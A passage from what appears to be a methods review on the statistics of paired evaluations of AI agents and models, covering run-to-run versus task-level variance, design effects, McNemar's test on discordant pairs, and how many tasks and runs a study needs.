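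Wang's example of the practical benefit uses HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and two typical models with success rates of about 50%:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many runs averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many runs averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

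In a second example, Wang tracked the scores of two versions of a model in training on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Both versions started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of the model. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. A paired analysis with one run per task gave a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7, or a p-value of about 0.09. When Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the z-score rose to 3.5, or a p-value of about 0.0005.

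Averaging five results can raise a z-score by a factor of at most √5 ≈ 2.2 if the measured difference stays the same. The increase from 1.7 to 3.5 is a factor of 2.1, so almost all of the original noise must have come from the runs. This agrees with Wang's estimate that the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from the runs. However, the five results came from five slightly different checkpoints, so the larger z-score is evidence about the average of those checkpoints. Five runs of the final model could have given a different result.

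### Where the pattern may not hold

Wang compares pairs of models or agents, not arms with and without help, and all the data come from tests that score answers as right or wrong. Two similar models tend to find the same questions hard, which keeps the effect variance, ω², small. A skill file that supplies one missing fact might do nothing on most tasks but turn certain failure into certain success on the few that need it. Its effect variance would then be large and its run variance almost zero.

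The split between run variance and effect variance also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short programs do, most of the variance was run variance at a temperature of 0.8 and effect variance at 0.2. The total was about the same at both temperatures, as in Miller's true/false example.

The rule for the total does not hold when models score near chance on multiple-choice questions. They are then mostly guessing independently, so the variance of the difference is closer to twice p(1 − p).

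The average over many runs may also be the wrong quantity to measure. In Wang's example, one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 90% chance. If users take a majority vote over many answers, both models approach 100% accuracy and the 30-point difference disappears. In another example, model A has a 10% chance of solving each question, while model B always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. B has the higher average, but if a reliable checker can pick out correct answers, A will solve every question given enough attempts, while B will stay at 50%.

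Enough runs can also make a trivial difference significant. If AI help raises the success rate from 60% to 61% on every task, ω² is zero, and repeated runs alone will eventually make the difference significant. Researchers should judge separately, before they see the data, whether a gain of one percentage point is worth having.

### Analysing several runs per task

The simplest sound analysis averages the runs within each task and arm, then takes the difference between arms for each task. A task with four successes in five runs with the help and two in five without it contributes a difference of 0.4. The standard deviation of the n differences, divided by √n, is the standard error for a claim about the task population. The analyst doesn't need to know ω² or σ² separately, because the spread of the differences already reflects both.

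Planning another study does require the separate components, and the obvious estimate of ω², the variance of the measured differences, is too high. In the running example with five runs per arm, that variance is 0.078, but only 0.03 of it is effect variance. The other 0.048 is run-to-run noise that remains after averaging five runs. Subtracting σ²_with/K and σ²_without/K corrects for this noise, with each run variance estimated from the disagreement between runs of the same task, using the usual K − 1 divisor. On MATH500 with five answers per question, Wang found that estimates without such a correction were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. More tasks don't help, because the error is in the same direction on each one.

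A study with only one run per arm cannot separate run variance from effect variance. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough for a useful estimate of the components of a single model's score.

Task-level records also give a far more precise estimate of run variance than overall scores do. Wang simulated five runs of 100 tasks, each with a 50% chance of success. Estimating run variance from the spread of the five overall scores gave an estimate with about 500 times the variance of one based on differences between runs on the same task. Researchers who publish only the total for each run therefore leave out most of the information about run variance.

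### False precision from pooling

Counting every run as an independent observation would make the standard error too small in the running example, which has 100 tasks and 20 runs per arm. The 2,000 pairs of runs would give a standard error of √(0.27/2,000), or about 1.2 points, instead of the correct 2.0.

Using the pooled standard error for a claim about the task population can produce many false positives. Suppose the help has an average effect of zero over all tasks of this kind, but helps on some and hurts on others, with ω² = 0.03. A test at the 5% level that uses the pooled standard error would give a significant result about 27% of the time, rising to about 57% with 100 runs per arm. The pooled standard error keeps shrinking towards zero as runs accumulate, while the true one can't fall below 1.7 points.

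For a fixed-task claim, pooling the pairs does little harm here because it gives 1.2 points, slightly above the correct 1.1. But pooling can make an interval too narrow or too wide. When Zhou and colleagues calculated the usual interval for a single model's success rate from all its runs together, it was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the problems tested. With intervals that accounted for the grouping, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard were too close to separate.

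Treating repeated runs of the same case as independent can change whether a result is statistically significant. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) tested agents on 40 invoice cases, running each case five times in each arm. Accuracy was 72% when one AI worker handled the whole calculation and 83% when two workers divided it. Santos averaged the five runs for each case and compared the arms case by case. The 95% interval for the 11-point gain ran from 1 to 21 points, and the p-value was 0.043, which rose to 0.17 after a correction for the four planned comparisons. A test that treated the 200 runs in each arm as independent would have given a p-value of about 0.008, and the result would have remained significant after the same correction.

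Repeated observations can also come from different models. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), three language models reviewed the same proposed code changes, and a change that is hard to review is hard for all three. In the pilot data, pooling the models' reviews gave a p-value of 0.044 for the effect of code quality. Grouping the reviews by code change raised it to 0.19, and grouping by repository raised it to 0.25.

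### The design effect

The design effect measures how much clustering inflates the variance, compared with the same number of independent observations. For clusters of m observations each, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the intraclass correlation. In a paired study with repeated runs, each task is a cluster of m = K paired differences, and ρ = ω²/(ω² + σ²_with + σ²_without). The running example has ρ = 0.03/0.27 ≈ 0.11, so 20 runs give a design effect of 3.1. The 2,000 pairs are worth about 640 independent ones.

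The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect. A task counts as at most 1/ρ independent pairs (nine here), however many times the agent repeats it. The limit can be much lower. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten repeated ratings of an item by a language model counted as only one to two independent ratings.

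Even a small correlation between runs on the same item can matter if there are many runs. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the notes that agents keep for themselves, used ten runs on each of 36 facts. The intraclass correlation was only 0.077, but the design effect was 1.69. Dividing by √1.69 would reduce one z-score from 1.99, just past the threshold for significance, to about 1.5. The paper treats the design effect as a rule of thumb and bases its conclusions on resampling whole facts.

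### Thirteen runs of 36 code-review tasks

The design effect can vary widely within one experiment. Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, tested two ways of giving review comments to AI models that edit R programs. In the control arm, the model received the requested changes as a plain list. In the other arm, each comment named a line and quoted the code it referred to. Seven models attempted 36 tasks 13 times in each arm, giving 468 pairs of runs per model and 6,552 runs overall.

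The table shows the results for the share of correct programs. Claude Opus is missing because it got every task right in both arms. The last column is 468 divided by the design effect.

| Model | Uplift in points | Intraclass correlation of paired differences | Design effect | Equivalent independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | +25.9 | 0.95 | 12.4 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | +30.6 | 0.67 | 9.0 | 52 |
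| Gemma 4 26B | +20.6 | 0.36 | 5.4 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9.2 | 0.11 | 2.4 | 195 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.9 | 0.14 | 2.7 | 173 |
| Claude Sonnet | −0.9 | 0.14 | 2.7 | 173 |

For Qwen3-Coder, running 13 pairs on each of the 36 tasks (468 pairs in total) reduced the standard error by only about 2% compared with running one pair per task. For Llama 3.1, whose intraclass correlation matches the running example, 13 runs reduced the standard error by about 58%.

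Qwen3-Coder is a clear exception to Wang's pattern because the effect of the anchored comments varied widely from task to task, while repeated runs of the same task nearly always gave the same result. The comments made no difference to its success rate on files under 100 lines, where the flaws were easy to find, but raised it by 23, 83 and 49 points on the three groups of larger files.

Lamberti's original plan treated pairs of runs as independent. A pilot of 42 pairs led to a recommendation of two runs per task in each arm, and the final choice was 13. The number of tasks turned out to matter most, but no calculation determined it. Lamberti's first analysis also tested individual runs, but a revision tested the 36 task averages instead.

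Repetition could not correct a fault that all the runs shared, either. The software serving the local models had silently cut off long prompts. Qwen3-Coder's uplift appeared to be 7.3 points with the faulty data, but was 25.9 points after Lamberti reran the affected tasks with the full prompts.

### Choosing a test

When each arm has one run per task and the outcome is pass or fail, researchers often use McNemar's test, which compares the number of tasks passed only with AI to the number passed only without it. The test assumes that pairs are independent, so it is unsuitable when repeated runs of the same task are pooled. Four other methods can handle several runs per task.

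A paired t-test divides the mean of the task-level differences by its standard error and compares the result with a t distribution. With many tasks, it works well even if the differences aren't normally distributed, because the average of many values is close to normal. With few tasks, it is exact only if the differences are normal, but differences in success rates often consist of many zeros and a few large values. The test does allow for uncertainty in the standard deviation, so with six tasks the 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors either side of the mean, instead of the 1.96 given by a normal distribution.

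The sign-flip test assumes that if AI help has no effect, the labels "with" and "without" are interchangeable on every task, so each task's difference was equally likely to have had the opposite sign. For n tasks, the analyst computes the average difference under all 2ⁿ combinations of signs. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed one. Lamberti used every combination for up to 20 tasks and 100,000 random combinations for 36 tasks.

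This test remains valid with very few tasks, but it may be unable to detect an effect. With six tasks, the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, which occurs when all six favour the help. With five tasks it is 0.0625, so no result can be significant at the usual 0.05 level. The level of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new claims requires at least nine tasks. The test is only approximate when the average effect is zero but the differences are not symmetric, as can happen when help does great good on a few tasks and slight harm on many.

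A task-level bootstrap draws n tasks at random from the n in the study, allowing repeats and keeping all the runs of a task together, then recalculates the uplift. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results forms the 95% confidence interval. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides this method and the sign-flip test in a Python package. Wang shows that the bootstrap, the direct variance formula and the sign test, a simpler relative of the sign-flip test, agree closely when there are many questions.

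With few tasks, bootstrap intervals are too narrow. For six tasks, the bootstrap interval is typically about 30% narrower than the t-test interval. If all six differences are positive, the bootstrap interval cannot include zero, because every resample has a positive average.

A mixed-effects model analyses individual runs while estimating the variation between tasks. It can handle unequal numbers of runs and additional variables, but it must let the effect of AI help differ from task to task. A model that lets only difficulty vary between tasks repeats the pooling error by comparing the uplift with run-to-run noise alone.

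Mixed models can be hard to fit. In Lamberti's main experiment, all 13 runs had the same result in 82% of the combinations of model, task and arm, so the standard logistic model had no finite solution, and Lamberti used a linear one instead. Across all the experiments, 42 of 89 linear fits ended at a boundary, with a variance of zero or a perfect correlation. Still, the mixed models and the sign-flip test led to the same decision in all 26 comparisons in the main experiment.

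The sign-flip test and the mixed model gave different results in some smaller follow-up experiments with 18 tasks and three new runs per task. Llama 3.1 got no programs right in one arm and 8.5% right in the other, with successes on nine tasks. Nine differences in the same direction are enough for a small p-value in a sign-flip test. The evidence was weak under the mixed model, which also accounted for how much the effect varied between tasks, and Lamberti sensibly did not call it strong.

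With several dozen unrelated tasks, the choice between these methods rarely matters much, provided the task is the unit of analysis. With fewer than about 20 tasks, the sign-flip test gives the safest p-value, and the t-test gives a reasonable rough interval. Bootstrap intervals and mixed-model p-values are much less reliable at that size.

### When tasks resemble one another

Averaging within tasks accounts for repeated runs, but the tasks may also come in groups. Ten bugs from one code repository share a style, a test framework and often the same obscure conventions. Miller found that ignoring such groups can make a standard error a third of its correct size. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and its standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points when the calculation allowed for the shared passages.

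Those figures are for single scores. In a paired study, related tasks cause a problem only if the help affects them similarly, because any difficulty they share cancels out. A skill file about one repository's conventions very likely would have similar effects on tasks from that repository.

Suppose that the 100 tasks in the running example come from ten repositories, with ten tasks from each, and that half of the effect variance is between repositories. The variance of the uplift becomes

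0.015/10 + (0.015 + 0.12/K + 0.12/K)/100

Clustering raises the standard error from 5.2 points to 6.4 with one run per arm, and from 2.0 to 4.2 with 20 runs. The increase is larger with 20 runs because clustering affects the variance that remains after averaging. At that point, only adding repositories would reduce the standard error substantially.

The remedy is to treat the repository as the unit, either by resampling whole repositories or by using a standard error that allows for correlation within them. Both methods need a fair number of repositories, or clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 and notes that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at a nominal 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

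Some groups are fixed by the design and should not be resampled. Lamberti chose six ranges of file size with six tasks in each, and the conclusions concern only those ranges, so the bootstrap resampled tasks within each range. But a program generated most of the tasks from common templates, and only 26 of the 129 review comments had distinct wording. Lamberti acknowledges that the 36 tasks may not be fully independent, which would make all the tests somewhat optimistic.

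An entire round of runs can also behave like one cluster. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, tested a simulated robot controller with and without a mechanism that takes over when the robot stalls. They repeated the same 324 attempts without the mechanism in 11 rounds, using identical code. The success rates of the rounds spanned 14.5 points, when independent attempts would be expected to span roughly 9, and the researchers found no cause for the excess.

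A disturbance that affects a whole round cancels only if it affects both arms equally, and a larger n or K does not reduce it. When Sheng and colleagues compared interventions from different rounds, they therefore also compared each one's gain over the unassisted runs in its own round. An agent study can get the same protection by alternating runs with and without the help, so that a slow server or an unannounced model update affects both arms.

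## What discordant pairs can and cannot show

Many studies run each task only once in each arm and score the result as a pass or a fail. Every task then falls into one of four groups. In the running example, the agent completed 45 of 100 tasks with the skill file and 40 without it, and the counts might be:

| | Passed without the file | Failed without the file |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with the file | 29 | 16 |
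| Failed with the file | 11 | 44 |

The 27 tasks with different results in the two arms are the discordant pairs. They consist of 16 gains, which the agent completed only with the file, and 11 losses, which it completed only without the file. The 29 tasks that passed in both arms count equally towards both success rates and cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other, so

uplift = (gains − losses) / n = (16 − 11) / 100 = 5 points

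The same 5 points could come from 5 gains and no losses, or from 40 gains and 35 losses. The success rates are 45% and 40% either way, but the first would be fairly good evidence that the file helps and the second would be almost no evidence. A study therefore needs to publish both counts, or at least their sum.

### McNemar's exact test

McNemar's test compares the gains with the losses. If the file makes no difference to the success rate, a discordant pair is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The p-value is then the probability that 27 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 11. The probability of 16 or more heads is 0.221, and doubling it to include the equally likely case of 11 or fewer gives p = 0.44.

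With 27 discordant pairs, measured uplift is significant at the 5% level only if at least 20 are gains. A split of 20 gains to 7 losses gives p = 0.019, while 19 to 8 gives p = 0.052. In a study of 100 tasks, 20 gains and 7 losses amount to a measured uplift of 13 points, far above the true uplift of 5 points.

The other 73 tasks do not affect the p-value. A split of 16 to 11 gives p = 0.44 whether the study has 100 tasks, for an uplift of 5 points, or 10,000 tasks, for an uplift of 0.05 points. Tasks with the same result in both arms help to estimate the size of the uplift, but not its direction.

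The p-value calculated earlier for this example from the standard error was 0.34. The exact test gives a higher p-value because the number of gains can only be a whole number and the test counts the full probability of the observed split. The mid-p variant counts half of that probability and gives 0.34 again. The choice of test matters only when the p-value is near the significance threshold. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared two language models on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag. The gap of 0.46 points had a p-value of 0.049 by the approximate version of McNemar's test and 0.054 by the exact version.

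### Why fewer than six pairs are never enough

If all d discordant pairs go the same way, the exact p-value is

p = 2 × (1/2)ᵈ

As in the sign-flip test, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625 with five discordant pairs and 0.031 with six. With fewer than six discordant pairs, no result can reach the 5% level, however many tasks the study has. Five gains and no losses in 500 tasks would still give a p-value of 0.0625.

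*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (Rykhtik, 2026) reports results on both sides of this limit. Two small models each attempted 72 programming tasks, with a second attempt whenever the first answer failed a simple public check. The second attempts produced six gains and no losses for one model (p = 0.031) and five gains and no losses for the other (p = 0.0625).

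For the model with five gains, the 95% bootstrap interval excluded zero (1.4 to 13.9 points), but the exact test was not significant. The bootstrap redraws from the observed tasks, none of which was a loss, so with 72 tasks even four gains would keep the interval above zero. Rykhtik sensibly relied on the exact test. After correction for the study's four planned comparisons, the lowest p-value was 0.125. The first result to pass would need eight pairs, all in the same direction.

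Six discordant pairs can give a significant result only if they all point the same way, and real results are seldom that one-sided. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, calculated how lopsided the true odds must be for the exact test to have 80% power. They planned to send models pairs of requests that differ only in the social group mentioned, and to count the pairs in which a model refuses one request and answers the other. The odds must be 96 to 4 with 6 discordant pairs, 84 to 16 with 15, and 77 to 23 with 25. They therefore enlarged this part of their design from 30 pairs of requests to 50. The odds in the running example are only about 59 to 41, which takes roughly 230 discordant pairs to detect.

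An experimenter can choose the number of tasks but not the number of discordant pairs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which compared several harnesses on 45 tasks, found so few discordant pairs that no comparison between two harnesses could have reached 80% power. Even if every discordant pair had favoured the same harness, the power would have been 62%, because there would often have been fewer than six such pairs.

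### Where discordant pairs come from

The number of discordant pairs to expect follows from the variances in the previous section. Score each task +1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The mean score is the uplift. The square of the score is 1 for a discordant pair and 0 for any other task, so the mean of the squares is the discordance rate. A variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which here is the discordance rate minus the squared uplift. With one independent run per arm, the variance of the difference on a task is also ω² + σ²_with + σ²_without. Setting the two expressions equal gives

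discordance rate = ω² + σ²_with + σ²_without + uplift²

In the running example, the discordant share is 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.0025 = 0.2725, or about 27 tasks in 100. Gains exceed losses by 5, so about 16 of these are gains and 11 are losses.

Most of these discordant pairs come from run-to-run variance rather than the file. If the agent ran all 100 tasks twice without the file, ω² and the uplift would both be zero, but the discordance rate would still be 24%, with about 12 apparent gains and 12 apparent losses in the second round. *After the Fix* makes the same point for a single task, where two runs with success probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), twice the run variance.

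A few studies have measured this background rate directly. In *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 48 tasks twice under identical conditions, and the outcome changed on 9 of them (18.75%). Halving that rate gives a run variance of about 0.09. With that much noise, a true effect would have to be about 18 percentage points for the study to have 80% power.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, switching the harness changed task outcomes about as often as rerunning the same harness did. With two Claude Opus models excluded, a rerun changed the outcome on 15.6% of tasks and a switch changed it on 13.3%. On a larger pool of tasks, the figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were 6.3% to 7.6% for a rerun and 6.9% to 7.8% for a switch. Without the reruns for comparison, a reader could easily have attributed every change seen after a switch to the harness.

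The background rate can differ sharply between two setups that look alike. *The Replay Gap* (2026) replaced the model partway through an agent's run and checked whether the next action differed from the original one. After an early switch, it differed in 73.9% of cases in one direction and 76.7% in the other. When the original model continued from the same point instead, its next action still differed in 35.2% and 5.6% of cases, so the switch added about 39 points in the first direction and 71 in the second. These figures are for single actions rather than completed tasks, but the same subtraction works for outcomes.

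For outcomes, the discordance rate between the arms minus the average of the two arms' own rerun rates exactly equals ω² + uplift², the mean of the squared per-task effects. In the running example, it is 27.25% − 24% = 3.25%. With 100 tasks, though, a discordance rate has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so this difference would be too small to detect.

All of this assumes the runs in the two arms are independent. If the arms share a random seed, their results may agree more often, which would make the discordance rate lower than the formula predicts.

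### Connor's sample-size formula

The discordance rate largely determines how many tasks a study needs. A formula that Connor published in the journal *Biometrics* in 1987, which *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* implements, gives the number as

n = [z₁√ψ + z₂√(ψ − δ²)]² / δ²

where ψ is the discordance rate and δ is the uplift as a fraction. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. The first square root is the standard deviation of a task's score if there is no uplift, and the second is the standard deviation if the uplift is δ. A true uplift of 5 points requires these numbers of tasks:

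| Discordance rate | Gains per 100 tasks | Losses per 100 tasks | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | 155 |
| 10% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 312 |
| 20% | 12.5 | 7.5 | 626 |
| 27.25% | 16.1 | 11.1 | 854 |

The running example needs more than five times as many tasks as a study in which nothing is lost, although the uplift is the same.

Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, used the exact test for the no-loss case and found that 157 tasks were needed, close to Connor's 155. Without losses, a result is significant if there are at least six gains. For an 80% chance of at least six, the expected number of gains must be about eight, and 157 tasks with a 5% gain rate give 7.85. Sethi used 60 tasks, which gave 7.9% power to detect a 5-point improvement.

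Connor's formula is an approximation. According to the statistical software company SAS, an alternative by Miettinen tends to be slightly more accurate but can underestimate the number of tasks needed.

Misusing a sample-size calculator can cause a much larger error. Many calculators are built for unpaired studies, and a user might adjust their answer for pairing by multiplying it by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the arms. Kotawala tried this with five tools, using success rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3. The correct answer was 1,028 tasks, but three of the tools led to 515 because their formula includes the variance of only one arm, while the difference between two arms contains the noise of both.

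The discordance rate is unknown before the study. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated it for language-understanding tests from the records of earlier models. Baseline accuracy and the expected improvement together explained 97% of the variation in how often two models agreed. New kinds of AI help have no such records, so an experimenter has to run a pilot or assume a cautious rate.

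Even a rough value can show that a study is too small. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) tested whether a model answers questions about long videos better when software selects the frames it sees than when the frames are sampled at equal intervals. On 200 questions, 22 gains and 15 losses gave an uplift of 3.5 points, but the minimum detectable effect was 8.5 points. On the full set of 900 questions, the uplift was 1.2 points. When Lin drew random subsets of 200 from the 900, the sign of the effect reversed in 36% of them. At the discordance rate of the smaller sample, detecting a true uplift of 1.2 points would take about 10,000 questions.

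### The error budget

Gains can come only from tasks that the agent fails without the help. The running example has 60 such tasks, so their number is not a practical limit. But if an agent already completes 95 of 100 tasks without the help, at most five gains are possible, and the p-value cannot fall below 0.0625 even if the help fixes every failure and causes no new ones.

Sethi calls this limit the error budget. The study examined controllers, programs that estimate how reliable a model's answer is and replace it if the estimate is low. In one part, a model answered 60 school mathematics problems and got 4 wrong. A perfect controller would have corrected all four and left the other answers alone, which gives a p-value of 0.125. The result needed six corrections to be significant, so this test could not have distinguished a perfect controller from one that did nothing. At the same error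 rate, the study would have needed about 120 problems for an 80% chance of at least six errors.

Sethi acknowledges not making this check in advance. It takes very little effort, since an experimenter can run the arm without AI help first and count the failures.

A second check is whether the intervention ever acted. In Sethi's main comparison on the mathematics problems, three controllers never replaced an answer, yet each showed one gain and no losses. The gain was on the same problem each time, and the model gave inconsistent answers to that problem when Sethi repeated an identical request at temperature 0. Each arm had requested its own first answer, so the gain almost certainly came from rerunning the model. The error budget limits how many failures an intervention can repair, but run-to-run variation can add other gains and losses.

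Rykhtik avoided that problem by using the same first answer in both arms. The model with six gains had initially failed 35 of the 72 tasks, but the public check wrongly accepted 17 of those answers, leaving 18 tasks on which a second attempt could help. The check rejected none of the correct answers, so losses were impossible in that comparison, and six gains were enough for an uncorrected p-value below 0.05.

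### Why a loss is not a harmed task

The 11 losses in the running example may not all be tasks that the file made worse. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, do interpret losses as tasks made worse. They tested three agents on 486 office tasks, such as answering questions about financial reports and editing spreadsheets, without skills and with each of three skill libraries. Across all comparisons, they counted 553 gains and 324 losses, and they write that every library "breaks some tasks the baseline had already solved".

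The counts don't establish how many tasks the libraries caused agents to fail. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, and Tank and Nama note that they did not estimate run-to-run variance. The 877 discordant pairs are 20% of the 4,374 comparisons. A run variance of 0.10 in each arm would produce about that many even if the libraries had no effect, and the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues studied had a typical run variance of about 0.11. Those were different agents and tasks, so the comparison does not prove that the losses are noise.

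All three libraries were also compared with the same run without skills, so one lucky success in that run could count as three losses. Tank and Nama attribute 32 of the 243 losses on spreadsheet tasks to the scoring, which used software that could not evaluate certain formulas.

The individual cases are better evidence of harm than the totals. In one, an agent calculating an average customs-duty rate answered correctly without skills but gave the same wrong figure, 38.757%, with each of the three skill libraries. Three unrelated errors would be unlikely to produce the same number. But the agent might sometimes make that mistake without skills too, and only more runs without them could rule this out.

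Zhang uses a simple example to show why losses and harm are different quantities. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task with or without help, so the help has no effect. If the two runs are independent, there is a loss 25% of the time, meaning the agent succeeds without the help and fails with it. If the runs always have the same result, there are never any losses. If they always have opposite results, there is a loss 50% of the time. The success rates and the true effect are the same in all three cases.

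With independent runs, the expected share of losses is the average over tasks of

μ₀(x) × (1 − μ₁(x))

which is the chance of success without the help times the chance of failure with it. This is above zero for any task with an uncertain outcome, whether or not the help affects it. In the running example a useless file would produce about 12 losses, one more than the useful file does. The same caution applies to gains, since a useless file would also produce about 12 of the 16.

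Repeating the runs a few times does not solve the problem. Zhang supposes that an agent attempts each task three times per arm, again with a 50% chance of success on each attempt. The two arms have the same number of successes with probability 20/64. Otherwise, each arm is equally likely to be ahead, so the arm with help is behind on 22/64 of tasks, or 34%. An analyst who counted those tasks as harmed would conclude that the help harms about a third of all tasks, when it harms none. Adding tasks would narrow the uncertainty around this estimate without correcting it.

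Adding runs would at first make it worse. With ten runs per arm, ties are rarer, and the help appears to harm 41% of tasks. The share approaches 50% as the number of runs grows, because the analyst counts every shortfall, however small, as harm.

### Measuring harm

Zhang defines the harmed share as the proportion of tasks whose expected outcome falls by more than a stated margin. If the margin is 10 points, a task that drops from 60% to 45% counts as harmed and one that drops from 60% to 55% does not. With a margin above zero, enough runs will separate real harm from noise.

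One method is to calculate a confidence interval for the effect on each task, with the intervals wide enough that all of them are likely to contain the true effects at once. The analyst then reports the share of tasks whose whole interval lies below the negative margin (confidently harmed) and the share with any part of the interval below it (possibly harmed). If every interval contains the true effect, the true share of harmed tasks lies between these two. Zhang found no study in the review that reported either share.

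The number of runs required may explain why. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a study needs about 93 runs per arm to have 80% power to detect a drop in success rate from 50% to 30% on one chosen task. If it must correct for 100 such comparisons, it needs about 220 runs per arm on each task. With the handful of runs that most studies can do, nearly every task would count as possibly harmed and almost none as confidently harmed.

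The alternative is a hierarchical model, which estimates the distribution of effects over all tasks without classifying each one. It needs fewer runs, but the answer depends on the shape the analyst assumes for the distribution. If the effects in the running example followed a bell curve, the file would lower the success rate on about 39% of tasks, and by more than 10 points on 19%. If all the uplift instead came from a 65-point gain on one task in 13, the average and variance would be the same and no task would be harmed. In both cases, the expected result is 16 gains and 11 losses per 100 tasks.

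A check that needs fewer runs is to repeat only the tasks that showed a loss, several times in each arm, and exclude the original runs from the calculation. The original runs would bias the result because the experimenter selected these tasks for having failed with the help and succeeded without it. The new runs don't have this bias, so if the help has no effect, they should show no difference on average. This check can confirm that some losses are real, but it misses harmed tasks that showed no loss the first time.

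*What Does a Harness Buy?* also used second runs to test whether disagreements persist. When it compared two Qwen models in the same harness, ten tasks favoured the same model both times and five switched to the other. This split has a p-value of 0.30, so it does not establish that the first run predicted which model would succeed on a given task in the second, even though the two models were different.

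## How many tasks and how many runs are needed

An experimenter who knows the smallest uplift worth detecting can use the variance formula to work out how large the study has to be. Miller gives the number of tasks as

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ²_with/K + σ²_without/K) / δ²

where K is the number of runs per task in each arm. As in Connor's formula, δ is the uplift as a fraction, and z₁ and z₂ are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% significance level and 80% power. They add up because a measured uplift must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and it will do so 80% of the time only if the true uplift lies another 0.84 standard errors higher. The true uplift must therefore be 2.80 standard errors. For an uplift of 5 points, the study has to bring the standard error down to about 1.8 points.

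If the number of tasks is already fixed, the same equation gives the minimum detectable effect:

δ = (z₁ + z₂) × √((ω² + σ²_with/K + σ²_without/K) / n)

In the running example, detecting a true uplift of 5 points takes these numbers of tasks and runs:

| Runs per task in each arm | Tasks | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 848 | 1,696 |
| 2 | 471 | 1,884 |
| 5 | 245 | 2,450 |
| 10 | 170 | 3,400 |
| 20 | 132 | 5,280 |
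| No limit | 95 | No limit |

Connor's formula gave 854 tasks for one run per arm, because it uses a slightly larger standard deviation for the case of no uplift.

Repeating runs reduces the number of tasks needed but increases the total number of runs. Multiplying the formula by 2K gives a total of about 1,507 + 188K runs, so each extra run per task in each arm adds about 188 runs. If suitable tasks are free and plentiful, the cheapest design is to run each task once in each arm.

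The required number of tasks is inversely proportional to the square of the difference to be detected, so detecting 2.5 points instead of 5 takes four times as many tasks. Raising the power from 80% to 90% takes 34% more tasks. Using the stricter significance level for new claims, 0.005, takes 70% more, or 1,438 tasks with one run per arm.

Miller suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000 questions. The figure comes from an example that needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models, with no run variance and an effect variance of 1/9. That effect variance is almost four times the one in the running example, where 262 tasks would be enough to detect a 3-point difference if run variance were zero. Two unrelated models may well differ that much in which questions they tend to fail. One agent with and without a skill file probably differs less, so the suggestion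 doesn't directly apply to that comparison.

A study needs more tasks when the tasks resemble one another. Miller shows how to calculate cluster-adjusted variances, which go into the same formula. If each repository supplies ten tasks and half of the effect variance lies between repositories, the requirement rises from 848 to 1,272 tasks with one run per arm, and from 132 to 556 with 20 runs per arm.

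### When tasks cost money

Most studies of a new kind of help need new tasks, and someone has to write them, check them and build the automated tests. Suppose that a task costs c_t to build and a run costs c_r. A study of n tasks then costs n(c_t + 2Kc_r). Substituting the formula for n and multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on K:

2c_rω²K + c_t(σ²_with + σ²_without)/K

The first is the cost of extra runs and the second is the cost of extra tasks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

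K = √(c_t(σ²_with + σ²_without) / (2c_rω²))

The best number of runs per task is the same for a 2-point uplift as for a 10-point one, because the expression for it does not include the size of the uplift. With the variances of the running example, the expression simplifies to K = 2√(c_t/c_r).

If a task costs $50 to build and a run costs $2, the best K is 10 runs per task in each arm. The study then needs 170 tasks and costs $15,300. With one run per arm, it would need 848 tasks and cost about $45,800. The total cost is fairly insensitive to K near the optimum, since 5 runs and 20 runs both cost about $17,150, only 12% more than 10. A rough estimate of the variances is therefore enough to choose K, although the number of tasks still depends on them directly. At these variances, a second run per arm is worthwhile if building a task costs more than half as much as a single run.

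The number of runs can also differ between the arms. Miller's formula allows this by dividing each arm's run variance by its own number of runs. For a given budget per task, the best ratio is

K_with / K_without = (σ_with / σ_without) × √(cost of a run without help / cost of a run with help)

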